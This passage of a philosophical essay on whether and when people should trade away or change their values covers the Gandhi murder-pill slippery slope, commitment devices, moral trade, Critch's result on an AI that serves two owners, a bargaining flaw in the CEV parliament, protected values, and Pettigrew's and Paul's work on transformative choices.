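| 97 to 100 | 96 | 1 to 4 | Yes |

The Gandhi at 6 refuses because he knows that the one at 5 would keep taking pills until he reached 0. Everyone from 7 to 11 can therefore rely on stopping at 6. The Gandhi at 12 refuses because the one at 11 would continue to 6, and the same reasoning makes every multiple of 6 a stable level. Starting from 100, the far-sighted Gandhi takes four pills and stops at 96. If he could swear an unbreakable oath, he would take five and stop at 95.

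The calculation shows that Gandhi can decide to take one step without deciding to go all the way. The Gandhis at 100 and 96 reason in the same way, but the first faces a drop of four points and the second a drop of six. One commenter on Alexander's essay was therefore too pessimistic in arguing that the first step commits Gandhi to the rest because each Gandhi can foresee the next one making a similar trade.

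If the tolerance is four points instead of five, the stable levels are the multiples of 5. Gandhi starts at one of them, 100. He would be happy at 99, but he refuses the first pill because it would lead him to keep taking pills until he reached 95, which is too far.

| Gandhi | Final level | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, tolerance 5 | 0 | $100 million |
| Far-sighted, tolerance 5 | 96 | $4 million |
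| Binding oath, tolerance 5 | 95 | $5 million |
| Far-sighted, tolerance 4 | 100 | $0 |
| Binding oath, tolerance 4 | 96 | $4 million |

The oath is worth $1 million to the more tolerant Gandhi and $4 million to the stricter one. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh describes the same effect in politics in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). People may block a law they think is good because they fear it will lead others to support a worse one. Volokh suggests that a firm constitutional right can make them more willing to accept small restrictions, because they worry less about large ones. Likewise, the stricter Gandhi can safely sell a little of his pacifism only if something will stop him from selling more.

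### Getting the tolerance slightly wrong

The far-sighted Gandhi needs to know a lot about his successors. Suppose that every Gandhi has a tolerance of five points but believes that his successors will have a tolerance of only four. He then expects them to stop at multiples of 5. At 100, he expects that taking a pill will lead him to 95, which he can accept. At 95, he expects the next stop to be 90, which he can also accept. He never reaches a level where he refuses, so he slides all the way to 0.

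So an error of one point removes the protection completely, and it's an easy mistake to make. People make it when they have an extra drink because they are sure they will refuse the next one. Mistakes in the other direction do less harm. If each Gandhi thought his successors had a tolerance of six, he would expect them to stop only at multiples of 7, and he would stop at 98.

Knowing that he is uncertain helps Gandhi, but doesn't make him safe. Suppose each Gandhi's tolerance depends on his mood when he gets the offer, and is equally likely to be four, five or six points. He knows his own mood but not those of his successors, so he takes a pill if the average outcome is acceptable. A refusal ends the offers for good. Starting from 100, he finishes at about 96 on average, much as before. But he now has a 20% chance of ending up below 95 and a 6% chance of ending up below 90, and there is no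 level at which he is certain to stop.

Even if Gandhi knew everyone's tolerance, he would also have to know when the offers would end. If the buyer could afford only 96 pills, the lowest possible level would be 4, and the stable levels would be 4, 10, 16 and so on up to 100. Gandhi would then refuse the first pill because of what would happen after 95 more, and nobody can plan a real life that precisely.

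### Fences, oaths and friends

A Schelling point is an option that people settle on because they expect others to settle on it. Alexander suggests that Gandhi choose a Schelling point, such as 95, and refuse to go past it.

An arbitrary stopping point can hold if Gandhi believes that passing it would take him further than he is willing to go. Another commenter noticed that Alexander's pill removes one percentage point of the original pacifism each time. If it removed 1% of whatever was left, Gandhi would still have about 37% after 100 pills and would never run out, so there would be no last pill to reason back from. If each Gandhi tolerated five more pills, any set of stopping places six pills apart would work, provided that they all expected one another to respect it. The Gandhi who had taken five pills would stop there if he believed that going on would take him to the eleventh, but he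 would carry on if he thought he could stop at the tenth.

Alexander gives the example of playing a computer game late at night. At midnight, ten more minutes always seem better than going to bed. But if he decided earlier in the evening to stop at midnight, he can tell himself that the alternative to stopping now is to play until morning. One reader instead sets an alarm for twenty minutes. If he still wants to continue when it rings, he sets it for ten, then five, and so on. As long as he keeps halving the time, he can't waste more than forty minutes in total.

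Gandhi can also ask somebody else to enforce the limit. In Alexander's version, he gives his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. At 95 he could make another $5 million by going down to 90, so the possessions have to be worth more than that to him. The pills don't change how much he values them, because they reduce only his reluctance to murder. An oath works for the same reason if he still cares about keeping his word. Either would be less reliable if the pills changed his values generally, since he might stop caring about his possessions or his promises.

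### The Russian and his wife

Someone who enforces a commitment may have to defy the person who asked for it. The philosopher Derek Parfit gives an example in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia expects to inherit vast estates. He wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise to refuse, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist.

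Years later the Russian asks his wife to revoke the document. Someone who has been made a promise can normally release the other person from it, as long as he is thinking clearly. A smoker who has asked a friend to withhold cigarettes can't release the friend by pleading for one, because addiction clouds his judgement. But the Russian is thinking clearly and has simply changed his mind. Parfit thinks the wife may still regard the promise as binding if she believes she made it to someone else, the young man she married, who is no longer there to release her.

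Parfit defends this way of thinking with the view that personal identity consists of connections such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits. These connections can be strong or weak, so a middle-aged man may be only weakly connected to his younger self. But Parfit also finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves by a promise.

Beck (1989) argues in *Parfit and the Russians* that these claims are inconsistent. If the older man is a different self, the young one had no right to give away his inheritance. Beck adds that the wife will have changed in twenty years, so by the same reasoning she might no longer be bound by her promise. The husband also keeps many of his memories, projects and character traits, and she made her promise to the whole man, not only to the socialist.

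Beck's objection seems right. The more the husband has changed, the less authority he has to release his wife, but the young man also had less authority over him. So the idea of successive selves can't explain why he should honour the arrangement. He might still do so because he respects the kind of person he was, or because he thinks people should keep their word even after they stop caring about their reason for giving it. Those are values he holds now, and if he has lost them too, only the law and his wife's refusal to release him will hold him to the arrangement.

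Gandhi at 95 has a more selfish reason to keep his oath, which holds even if he doesn't care what his earlier self wanted. He would like to stop at 90, but he isn't sure his successors will. If he breaks the oath he made at 100, he has good evidence that Gandhis break their oaths, so he can't count on a new oath to stop him at 90. This reason is weaker if he feels sure his successors will stop, which is when he is most likely to be making the one-point mistake.

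### Values that grow back

Alexander's pills have permanent effects. If a value tends to recover, the same offer can be harmless. Suppose Gandhi takes one pill a year and regains half of his lost pacifism before the next. He is down by 1 point after the first pill, 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third, and he never loses more than 2. He could sell a pill every year for the rest of his life. In general, if he takes *p* pills a year and regains a fraction *r* of the loss between doses, the most he can lose is

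p / r

If he recovered a tenth of the loss each year, he would lose up to 10 points. With no recovery, he could keep losing points until he reached the end of the scale. More frequent offers would also increase the loss. If he took ten pills a year and recovered half of the loss each year, he could still be down by 20 points.

Some of the evidence about real people suggests that their values recover after being shifted. Most of the effect of an AI's arguments on people's opinions had disappeared several months later, and people in the Dutch surveys seemed to fluctuate around fairly steady values. But if Allport is right that people come to want for its own sake what they first wanted as a means, some changes become stronger with practice. A lawyer who takes one case purely for the money may be as idealistic as ever the next month. If she does it for ten years, her friends, habits and mortgage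 may all have adjusted to her new priorities, leaving little to draw her back to the old ones.

A value might also recover from small losses but not from large ones, like a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl unless somebody pushes it over the rim. A fence just inside the rim would be much less arbitrary than Alexander's, because every Gandhi who still wanted to be a pacifist would have the same reason to stay behind it. But nobody knows where the rim is, and a person who has recovered from four small compromises may take that as evidence that she can recover from a fifth, larger one.

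Whether the old values can recover also affects the price of a change. Miller and colleagues note that others will trust an agent's new values less if they suspect it might revert to the old ones. A buyer who wants to make Gandhi permanently less pacifist won't pay much for a pill that wears off. So the changes that are safest to sell, because they wear off, will often fetch the least. If somebody keeps offering a million dollars for a tiny change, Gandhi should ask how long the buyer expects it to last.

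## What can people with different values gain by trading, and what do they lose?

The buyer in the Gandhi example wants him to give up some of his pacifism. Most people who disagree with someone about morality would settle for a change in his behaviour, because that is mainly what they want. If Alex the painter still loves music and paints only because Beth is composing for him, he has changed his behaviour without changing his values. He can still judge the deal by the values he had when he made it, and leave if it goes badly.

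### A vegetarian and a donor

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a deal between two friends. Victoria doesn't eat meat because farm animals suffer. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, doesn't think animals matter morally, and eats meat because it is convenient. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian as long as Victoria gives 1% of her income to poverty charities.

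Suppose Victoria earns $40,000 and already gave these charities $100 a year. The charities now get an extra $300, which Paul thinks is well worth a small inconvenience. Victoria roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering by giving money she would never have given for the sake of the poor alone. Each thinks the deal makes the world better, and neither has changed their mind about animals or poverty.

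Even direct opponents can trade. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. If they both like Oxfam, they can give it the whole $2,000 instead and leave the balance between the two campaigns roughly unchanged. This can work even if they don't think the campaigns are equally effective. If each thinks a dollar does twice as much for their own side as for the other, then each values the original pair of donations as much as a single $500 donation to their own side. Both should still take the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

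The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc points out in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025) that moral trade differs from ordinary trade. Someone who likes blueberries is lucky to meet someone who prefers raspberries, because they can swap. But Victoria would be better off if Paul cared about animals as she does, because he would then be vegetarian without her giving anything in return. A moral trade is therefore always second best for the people who make it, and each still has a reason to try to change the other's values.

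The trade itself may change a person's values. Ord borrows Aristotle's idea that people become just by doing just things, and suggests that a person who gives up meat as part of a deal may grow more compassionate. Ord counts this in favour of moral trade. Paul might not, since he agreed only to change his diet. If Allport is right that means turn into ends, ten years of compromising on what one does can change what one cares about, without anyone having accounted for that change in the deal.

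### Would Paul have given up meat anyway?

Victoria can't monitor everything Paul eats, so she has to trust him to keep to the deal. Ord calls this a problem of factual trust. To reduce it, the friends can check in with each other once a year, inspect receipts, or each put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat. Because either can end the deal, both have a reason to keep to it for as long as they want it to continue.

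Counterfactual trust is harder to establish. Victoria gets nothing for her money if Paul would have become a vegetarian that year anyway, and Paul himself may not know whether he would have. Receipts can't show this either, and the doubt grows with time. If Paul comes to care about animals after ten years, Victoria is then paying for something he would do for free. Ord recommends short deals between people who know each other well.

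An offer can also create the behaviour it is meant to stop. Someone with no objection to eating meat might start eating it in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord thinks this could reduce the gains from moral trade but not turn them into losses, because people would stop making offers that they believed made things worse. That seems too optimistic, because the vegetarian may not be able to tell when her offers make things worse. She can see the man who stopped eating meat, but she can't count the strangers who started in the hope of a similar offer.

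People have made some trades of this kind. Before the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes. A supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely fought state could vote for Al Gore, while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. Thousands of people posted offers. Another site, Repledge, planned to cancel Republican donations against Democratic ones in 2012 and send the money to charity, but it closed before anyone could use it.

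### Two owners and one machine

Instead of trading one act at a time, two parties can build a single agent to serve them both. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, mentions a couple with a household robot and two countries that share a powerful AI system. The simplest plan is to give the machine a weighted sum of its owners' utility functions:

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this plan. Roughly, if the machine maximises expected utility, everyone agrees about the probabilities, and the machine prefers one option to another whenever both owners do, then it must be maximising some weighted sum of the owners' utilities. The owners then only have to bargain over the weights.

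The theorem applies only when the owners agree about the probabilities. Suppose Ines and Jo each want as much as possible of a $100 fund for their own cause. Ines is 90% sure it will rain tomorrow, and Jo is 90% sure it won't. An even split gives each $50. If the machine instead gives everything to Ines when it rains and everything to Jo when it doesn't, each expects $90 on average. Both prefer this, but a machine with fixed, equal weights ranks it no higher than the even split, because every way of dividing the fund gives the same total.

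Critch works out what the machine must do if no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other. It must judge how well a plan serves each owner by that owner's own beliefs, and multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the machine then observed. Suppose Ines and Jo start with weights of 0.5, and Ines gave rain a probability of 0.9 while Jo gave it 0.1. If it rains, Ines's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Jo's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so Ines's aims now count nine times as much as Jo's. The weighted sum stays fixed in the special case where the owners have the same beliefs, as *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later paper on this result, also shows.

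A small disagreement about probabilities can eventually have a huge effect on how much weight each person's values get. Suppose Ines thinks that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, Jo thinks it is fair, and Ines is right. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, Ines has about 7.5 times Jo's weight. After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, she has more than 500 million times as much. The machine now gives Jo's values almost no weight because she was slightly wrong about a coin, even though her values are no worse than before.

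Jo accepted these terms because she expected to win. Critch assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Jo treated Ines's confidence as evidence about the coin, they would disagree less and have less to bet on. But anyone who signs a contract like this stakes her values on her beliefs being right, and she may not realise it.

### Is a merged aim a slightly wrong one?

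The merged aim includes everything Jo cares about, along with everything Ines cares about. Optimising it resembles the situation Yudkowsky warned about, because the aim differs from Jo's own values, but his worst cases involve a copy of human values that leaves out something essential. How badly Jo does depends mostly on whether she and Ines need the same resources and on how much good each extra unit of them does.

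Let *x* be a party's share of some fixed resource, such as all the matter that people could ever reach. If its values are linear, a share of *x* is worth *x*, so twice as much is always twice as good. If its values saturate, they level off as the share grows. One formula with this shape is

value = x / (x + 0.01)

With half of the resource, the party gets a value of 0.5 / 0.51, or 0.980. With all of it, the value is 1 / 1.01, or 0.990, so half gives the party 99% of its maximum.

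| Share of the resource | Linear values: percentage of maximum | Saturating values: percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 51% |
| 10% | 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two linear parties who want different things from the same resource can only divide it, and whatever one gains, the other loses. Suppose a machine maximises a weighted sum of their values, with a weight of 0.51 for Ines and 0.49 for Jo. Every unit adds slightly more to the total in Ines's hands, so the machine gives her the whole resource. Jo gets nothing, even though the formula includes her values completely and correctly. Linear parties should therefore bargain over shares or agree to a lottery instead of relying on the weights to produce a fair split.

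The result is much better when one party's value is linear in the resource and the other's saturates. If each party's outcome is scored from 0 to 1, with 1 as its own maximum, and the scores are weighted equally, the total is highest when the saturating party gets about 9% of the resource and the linear party gets 91%. Both then achieve about 91% of their maximum. An even split would give the saturating party 99% of its maximum and the linear party only 50%.

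How much someone loses by trading away control of most of the future depends on how her values scale with resources. If they saturate as in the table, she can give up 90% of the resource and lose only 8% of the value she could have had. If they are linear, she loses 90%. A man who wants a healthy family, close friends and interesting work should trade away most of his galaxies if he can get something for them. He should be less willing to do so if he also wants as many listeners as possible for his songs.

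But the formula counts only what happens inside a party's own share. Someone who can't accept a world with torture in it won't be satisfied with a pleasant 10% if the owner of the other 90% uses it for torture. The 10% is also worth having only if its owner can keep it. Selling control is riskier than selling resources, because whoever controls everything else may later take the 10% too.

### How much could trade rescue?

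Reflection might not bring people to the same values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion to *No Easy Eutopia*, examines whether trade could still produce a very good future. In its scenario, a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, comes to hold the correct moral view and acts on it.

In the most hopeful example of such a trade, most people want a utopia of a familiar kind, and a smaller group of utilitarians wants the greatest possible total well-being. The majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy they can reach. Both get almost everything they wanted, because the majority would gain little from having more than one galaxy. Advanced technology might also make contracts impossible to break, so neither side would have to trust the other to keep the deal.

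Sometimes one resource can serve two values. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they can create beings who are both blissful and wise. Forethought calls this a hybrid good. It expects hybrid goods to be rare between linear views, because the best ways to produce bliss and wisdom per unit of energy are probably each very specific. A compromise would then do badly by both standards.

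Similar values can make a trade harder. Annie and Bob both think worship matters most, but they worship different gods, and no single act of worship serves both. Either could more easily make a deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment. We would expect this if value is fragile.

The gains from trade also depend on when people bargain. A person with modest means mostly wants things she can get enough of, such as a home and good health, so a bargain made now could satisfy her with few resources. Once she is very rich, she has all of those, and her remaining wants may be for things she can never have enough of. Two groups that could easily have reached a deal while poor might therefore have little to offer each other once they own galaxies.

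Forethought concludes that if nobody carried out threats, trade would lead to a mostly great future on most of the moral views it considers, but it is much less optimistic about views that are linear in resources. Trade also has to be possible. A dictator has nobody to bargain with, and a majority could ban something that a minority values above all else, even if the majority hardly cares about it.

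### When cruelty pays

Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She could offer to stop mistreating them in exchange for money, but she could also threaten to mistreat many more unless he pays. If Bob pays, he loses resources he would have used well. If he refuses and Alice carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, he would probably have been better off if Alice had never existed, which isn't true of Victoria and Paul.

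A few carried-out threats could outweigh a lot of good. If people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, and a unit of misery counts as much as 50 units of anything good, the total is 99 − 50 = 49 out of a possible 100, so the threats have destroyed about half the value of the future. Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of what they own to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Unbreakable contracts don't obviously help, because they can make threats believable as well as promises.

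Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a well-known plan for combining everyone's values, turned out to reward this kind of preference. In a later version, a parliament with one delegate for each person's extrapolated wishes negotiates over what the AI should do. Roughly, a proposal with 1% of the votes has a 1% chance of winning. This is supposed to encourage compromise, because even a small group has something to trade.

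Suppose 99 delegates want a future that each of them values at 100, and the last delegate wants to fill the universe with statues, which the others value at 0. If they can't agree, the others expect 0.99 × 100 = 99, so they will give up at most one point to win the sculptor over. Now suppose the last delegate wants to torture everyone else for as long as possible, which the others value at −10,000. Without a deal they expect

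0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −1

They would now accept an empty universe, worth 0, to avoid the vote. The cruel delegate has one vote, like the sculptor, but can demand a hundred times as much, and would gain more power by being crueller. Nobody has to bluff or threaten, because the delegate sincerely wants the torture and the rules turn that desire into bargaining power.

The same rules would affect much more ordinary disagreements. Two animal rights campaigners might sound identical in public, but one wants animals not to suffer and the other wants meat-eaters punished for their impurity. The second would have far more influence in the parliament, although most people in the movement might be like the first.

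The flaw went unnoticed for years, and Arbital's article on CEV gained a warning about it in 2023. The idea of a parliament came from a proposal for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The flaw did little harm in that setting because few moral theories count harm to other theories as good, but among billions of people, some will want others to suffer.

One defence is that there may be a limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone. If the torture counted as only −100, the others would expect 98 without a deal and give up at most two points. But an AI trying as hard as it could to make people suffer could probably find something that anyone would rate very low. Another suggestion is to ignore a preference about a person unless it shows concern for her well-being or she would agree to let it count. That would exclude the torturer's preference, but it might also exclude the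 common wish to see murderers in prison.

### Things people say they won't sell

All these bargains assume that people will trade their values off against something, but many say they won't. In 1997 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca used the term "protected values" for values that people refuse to trade for any benefit. Philip Tetlock and his colleagues wrote in 2000 about "taboo trade-offs", in which someone weighs something sacred against money. Their participants disapproved of a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a large sum. They thought worse of him if he decided slowly, even when he chose the boy.

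Someone who really placed infinite value on a forest would have to spend her whole income on the slightest reduction in its risk of fire, and hardly anyone lives like that. Baron and Leshner suspected that people say they would never trade away a protected value because they haven't thought of a hard enough case. Poliquin's *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* (2010) reports that the two asked people to imagine exceptions. When people could think of one, they dropped the protected value about 10% of the time.

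Poliquin ran a similar test with 76 people. About 72% couldn't imagine any case in which a factory might acceptably dump waste in a river, but only 41% felt that way about dropping a nuclear bomb on civilians. They had heard arguments for bombing Hiroshima but may never have heard one for dumping waste, so the gap presumably doesn't mean they cared more about rivers than about cities. When Poliquin then asked whether specific trade-offs were acceptable, people abandoned 17% of their protected values. When they had to name their own price and could answer that no price would do, they abandoned only 3%.

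Some people with protected values did name a price. They generally asked for more than other people did. Other people asked for proportionately more when the loss was larger, but those with protected values didn't. Their prices, like the sums people offered to save drowning birds in Desvousges's study, seem to reflect concern without setting a rate at which they would trade.

Most people accept some moral bargains. In 2024, Pelc asked 2,244 Americans to imagine that they and a political opponent were each about to give $100 to opposite sides, and whether they would agree to both give the money to a charity instead. For donations to Democrats and Republicans, 86% said yes, compared with 73% for donations to groups for and against abortion rights. In a second survey of 2,139 Democrats and Republicans, in the last days before the presidential election, 83% agreed to redirect the party donations,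 as did 78% of strong partisans.

Nobody in these surveys had to give up real money, so the figures probably overstate how many people would make such a trade. The reasons for hesitating are more informative. On party donations, 27% were mainly worried that the other person would cheat, and only 4% that they would be betraying their own beliefs. On abortion, the share worried about betraying their own beliefs rose to 12%.

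Pelc also told some people beforehand that members of Congress trade votes, expecting this to make the deal seem normal, but it made them less willing to accept the deal. The effect was concentrated among people who judge acts by duties and disappeared among those who judge them by results. Pelc suggests that the comparison made people see a charitable agreement as a grubby political deal, which would fit Tetlock's findings.

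### A value or a bargaining position?

A refusal doesn't show how much somebody cares. A carpet seller who says he would never sell a rug for $200 may sell it for $250. If people with sacred values were only bargaining in the same way, a better offer should make them more willing to trade.

In 2007 the psychologist Jeremy Ginges and his colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about imaginary peace deals that required them to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Those who did hold it sacred opposed a deal more when it included money. But they became less hostile if the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

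The response to money is hard to explain as haggling, since the participants were answering a questionnaire and couldn't get a higher price by sounding angry. They may have wanted to send a message to politicians who would read the results, though. A bargaining position can also be sincere. In Miller and colleagues' example, an agent that can't bear to accept less than $80 of the $100 does better because its feelings are real. People who get angry when someone tries to buy them may have picked up the habit partly because it works, and they would feel just as angry in an anonymous survey as in a negotiation.

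The response to the other side's sacrifice is harder to reconcile with an absolute attachment to the land, because that sacrifice doesn't return any of it. Perhaps the participants also valued respect, and the concession gave them some. Or perhaps they valued the land for its own sake and also valued not being the sort of people who sell it, so they could accept a shared sacrifice but not a purchase. In that case the refusal does express a terminal value, but one about conduct, like the woman's belief that she must not murder.

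We could help separate these motives by supposing that nobody would ever learn of the sale and that it wouldn't affect later negotiations. Someone who would now take the money was protecting her reputation or her side's position. Someone who still refuses is more likely to hold a terminal value, though it could concern either the land or her own part in selling it. She may also not trust herself with small offers and so follow a rule against hearing any, which would make Gandhi safer too.

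## Which changes to one's values are acceptable?

A woman who refuses to sell land she holds sacred might be glad ten years later if she did sell it. Her later self would think refusing was a mistake, while her present self would see the change of mind as a betrayal of her values, and neither is a neutral judge. If she judged every change by her present values, she could never grow in a direction she doesn't already favour. But she also can't accept every change she would later approve of, because some changes would produce that approval by altering the values she judges by.

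### Asking before and afterwards

Governments face a small version of this problem when they nudge people, steering a choice by how they present it, such as by listing healthy dishes first on a menu. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it influences would judge themselves better off afterwards, given full information and time to think. This test works well for someone who wants to stay healthy but keeps ordering chips. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, admits that the test is ambiguous when the nudge helps to create the preference that people judge it by.

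The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2021) gives an extreme example in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. He imagines being firmly against adopting a child, because he values his friends and his work at a club for disabled adults. The government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail on him until he adopts. Months later it reveals what it did, and he says he is glad, because by then the child is the most important thing in his life. The nudge passes the test, although it seems plainly wrong.

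Expecting to be glad of a choice can also be a bad reason to make it when nobody has been manipulated. In another of Pettigrew's cases, adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, Deborah has a virus that would give a baby conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around 40. Waiting three months would avoid this risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and wouldn't swap it for any other, so she'll be glad she went ahead, but she should obviously still wait.

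Asking whether the present self approves of a change avoids these results and still allows some growth. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more. Giang expects this to happen if he spends time with his friend Gail, so he can approve of the change in advance. The test is too strict for people who don't yet see the point of what they would come to value. For example, many happy parents once didn't see the point of having children.

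Perhaps a change in values should need the person's approval both before and afterwards. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows that even this test can fail. He imagines someone who slightly prefers a life with children to one without, and would still prefer it after adopting. But becoming a parent would make this person value either life much less than they do now. They would approve of adopting both before and after, yet they would be better off staying childless with a slight regret.

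Sometimes a person would regret either choice. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, wants to write a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards so that the novel no longer met them, and she would wish she hadn't written it. If she didn't write it, her standards would stay the same and she would wish she had.

### Choices nobody can assess in advance

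Asking for a person's approval in advance assumes that she can tell what she would be approving. The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts this for what she calls transformative experiences, which teach people something they could learn only by having the experience and also change their core preferences. In *Vampires and life decisions*, an essay for Oxford University Press, she imagines being offered a painless bite that would turn her into a vampire for ever. All her friends have accepted and love it, but they say a human couldn't understand why. Paul argues that she can't rationally accept or refuse on the basis of what being a vampire would be like, and that the choice to have a first child is much the same.

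Other philosophers think people can know enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Harman's suggestion that looking after a much younger sibling gives some idea of what parenthood is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everybody enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe the experience. Looking would be reasonable. Paul replies that someone who looks because others enjoyed it is relying on the value they found in the experience, and that a personal choice should rest on its value to the person choosing.

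The box case is easy because everyone reacts the same way. Suppose instead that half of new mothers find childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who refuse an epidural do. Sarah Moss points out that a woman who might belong to the second group doesn't know that her chance is a half. Other people's reports are useful, but she also needs to know which of those people she resembles.

Paul suggests deciding by whether one wants to discover who one will become. That seems sensible for parenthood or emigration, but a bad way to decide whether to take a murder pill. Gandhi can refuse the pill without knowing what it feels like to be a killer, because he objects to the deaths. The difficulty Paul raises is therefore much greater for values that depend on what a life is like from the inside than for values about what happens to other people.

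### Wanting to want something

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, asks whether people want to be moved by the desires they have. His unwilling addict craves a drug and wishes the craving didn't move him. His willing addict is happy to be moved by it. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that the willing addict would do whatever was necessary to get the desire back if it faded. A third addict, the wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

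Like Lewis's account of valuing, this separates cravings from values. It also explains how Giang can want to change even though he still values seriousness. But it counts the willing addict's addiction as acceptable, and if a drug or a propagandist altered what people want to want, those people would no longer object to the change.

Pettigrew asks when a person has to endorse a desire. If they have to endorse it while they have it, the willing addict passes. Requiring them to endorse it beforehand rules out the addict, but also many contented parents, who didn't want a parent's priorities before they had them.

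### How the change came about

We could instead judge a change by its cause. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster contrasts the fox, whose desires adjust through a mechanism he isn't aware of, with a Buddhist who deliberately trains himself to want less. Elster uses the fox's kind of adjustment to argue against the utilitarian idea that people should get what they want. If people's wants always adapted to whatever they had, any policy would satisfy them, so a government couldn't use their satisfaction to choose between policies.

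In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2001) discusses the real case of Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Nussbaum reports that Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. She eventually left, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Part of the change was in her beliefs rather than in her values, since she had never liked being hit. But if someone had asked her early on whether she wanted to become a woman who insisted on her rights, she might have said no. Giving her earlier self a veto would then have protected the arrangement in which she had learned to expect so little.

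Nussbaum assesses preferences partly by how they arose and partly against a list of central capabilities that people need for a decent life. She argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for policy. Using the list avoids tracing the history of every preference, but somebody must defend what goes on it, including to people who have preferred to do without those capabilities.

It is also hard to say what a sound process is. If people must consciously control the process, hardly any childhood qualifies. If they only have to keep the value after learning how they got it, the man whose government tricked him into adopting a child qualifies easily. A more useful question is whether the same method would have worked equally well for the opposite value. Subliminal messages could presumably have put him off children just as effectively, whereas the effect of a year looking after a friend's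 baby would have depended on what he found. Upbringing does rather badly on this test, since similar methods teach children opposite religions. Adults therefore have a reason to re-examine what they grew up with, but parents can't avoid the problem by teaching their children nothing.

### Weighing every self

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for all of them. The present self scores each possible life by a weighted average of how much each self in that life would value it. In his examples, the present self gets a weight of ¾ and the future self gets ¼.

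| Case | How he values life as a parent before adopting | How he values it afterwards | Weighted value of adopting | Value of staying childless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | 8 | 128 | 38 | 12 |
| Unhappy parent | 128 | 12 | 99 | 120 |

The happy parent's 38 is ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128. If either man stays childless, his values don't change, so the weights make no difference. The method recommends adoption for the first man and not for the second, which is what Pettigrew wants. The exact weights hardly matter for the first man, because the method recommends adoption as long as his future self gets more than a thirtieth of the total weight. Oddly, Pettigrew starts by saying that it seems illegitimate for a government to nudge the happy parent into adopting, but his own test allows it with these numbers.

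A self with intense values can outweigh all the others. If a pill made someone value lamp-posts at a million, the method would recommend taking it at almost any weight we gave that future self. Pettigrew lets people ignore a self whose values they find morally abhorrent, but loving lamp-posts is only silly. We could prevent this by putting every self on the same scale, with its worst option at 0 and its best at 1, but that would give bad advice to the unhappy parent. His selves would all rate adoption at 1 and staying childless at 0, so the method would recommend adoption even though he would be miserable as a parent.

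According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul has a related objection. She doubts that we can meaningfully compare how strongly different selves value things, and she thinks it is wrong to treat one's own future self like another person. Pettigrew has a method for putting different selves' values on a common scale, but whether any such method works is unresolved. These objections count more against combining those values numerically than against giving later selves some weight.

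### Learning to value something

Most of these tests treat a change in values as something a person accepts or refuses at a single moment. In her book *Aspiration*, the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people often work towards a value they don't yet fully hold. A student might take a course in classical music because she suspects there is more in it than she can hear. She doesn't yet have a music lover's reason for listening. Callard calls the reason she does have "proleptic". Readings' *Aspiration*, a description of the book, explains this as an acknowledged, defective version of a reason the student expects to grasp later.

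Callard applies this to parenthood too. Thomason explains in *Aspiration*, a review of the book, that people usually fantasise about parenthood, read about it and watch other people's children before deciding to become parents. The decision is one event in a longer change rather than a leap into the unknown. This makes Paul's vampire a poor model for most parents, since a person can't become a vampire gradually.

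A critical review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, finds the theory "more baffling than enlightening". It objects that Callard's aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them. That objection seems fair if the music student is supposed to get no enjoyment from the music. But most learners presumably enjoy some of it, and this helps them tell whether there is anything there to learn.

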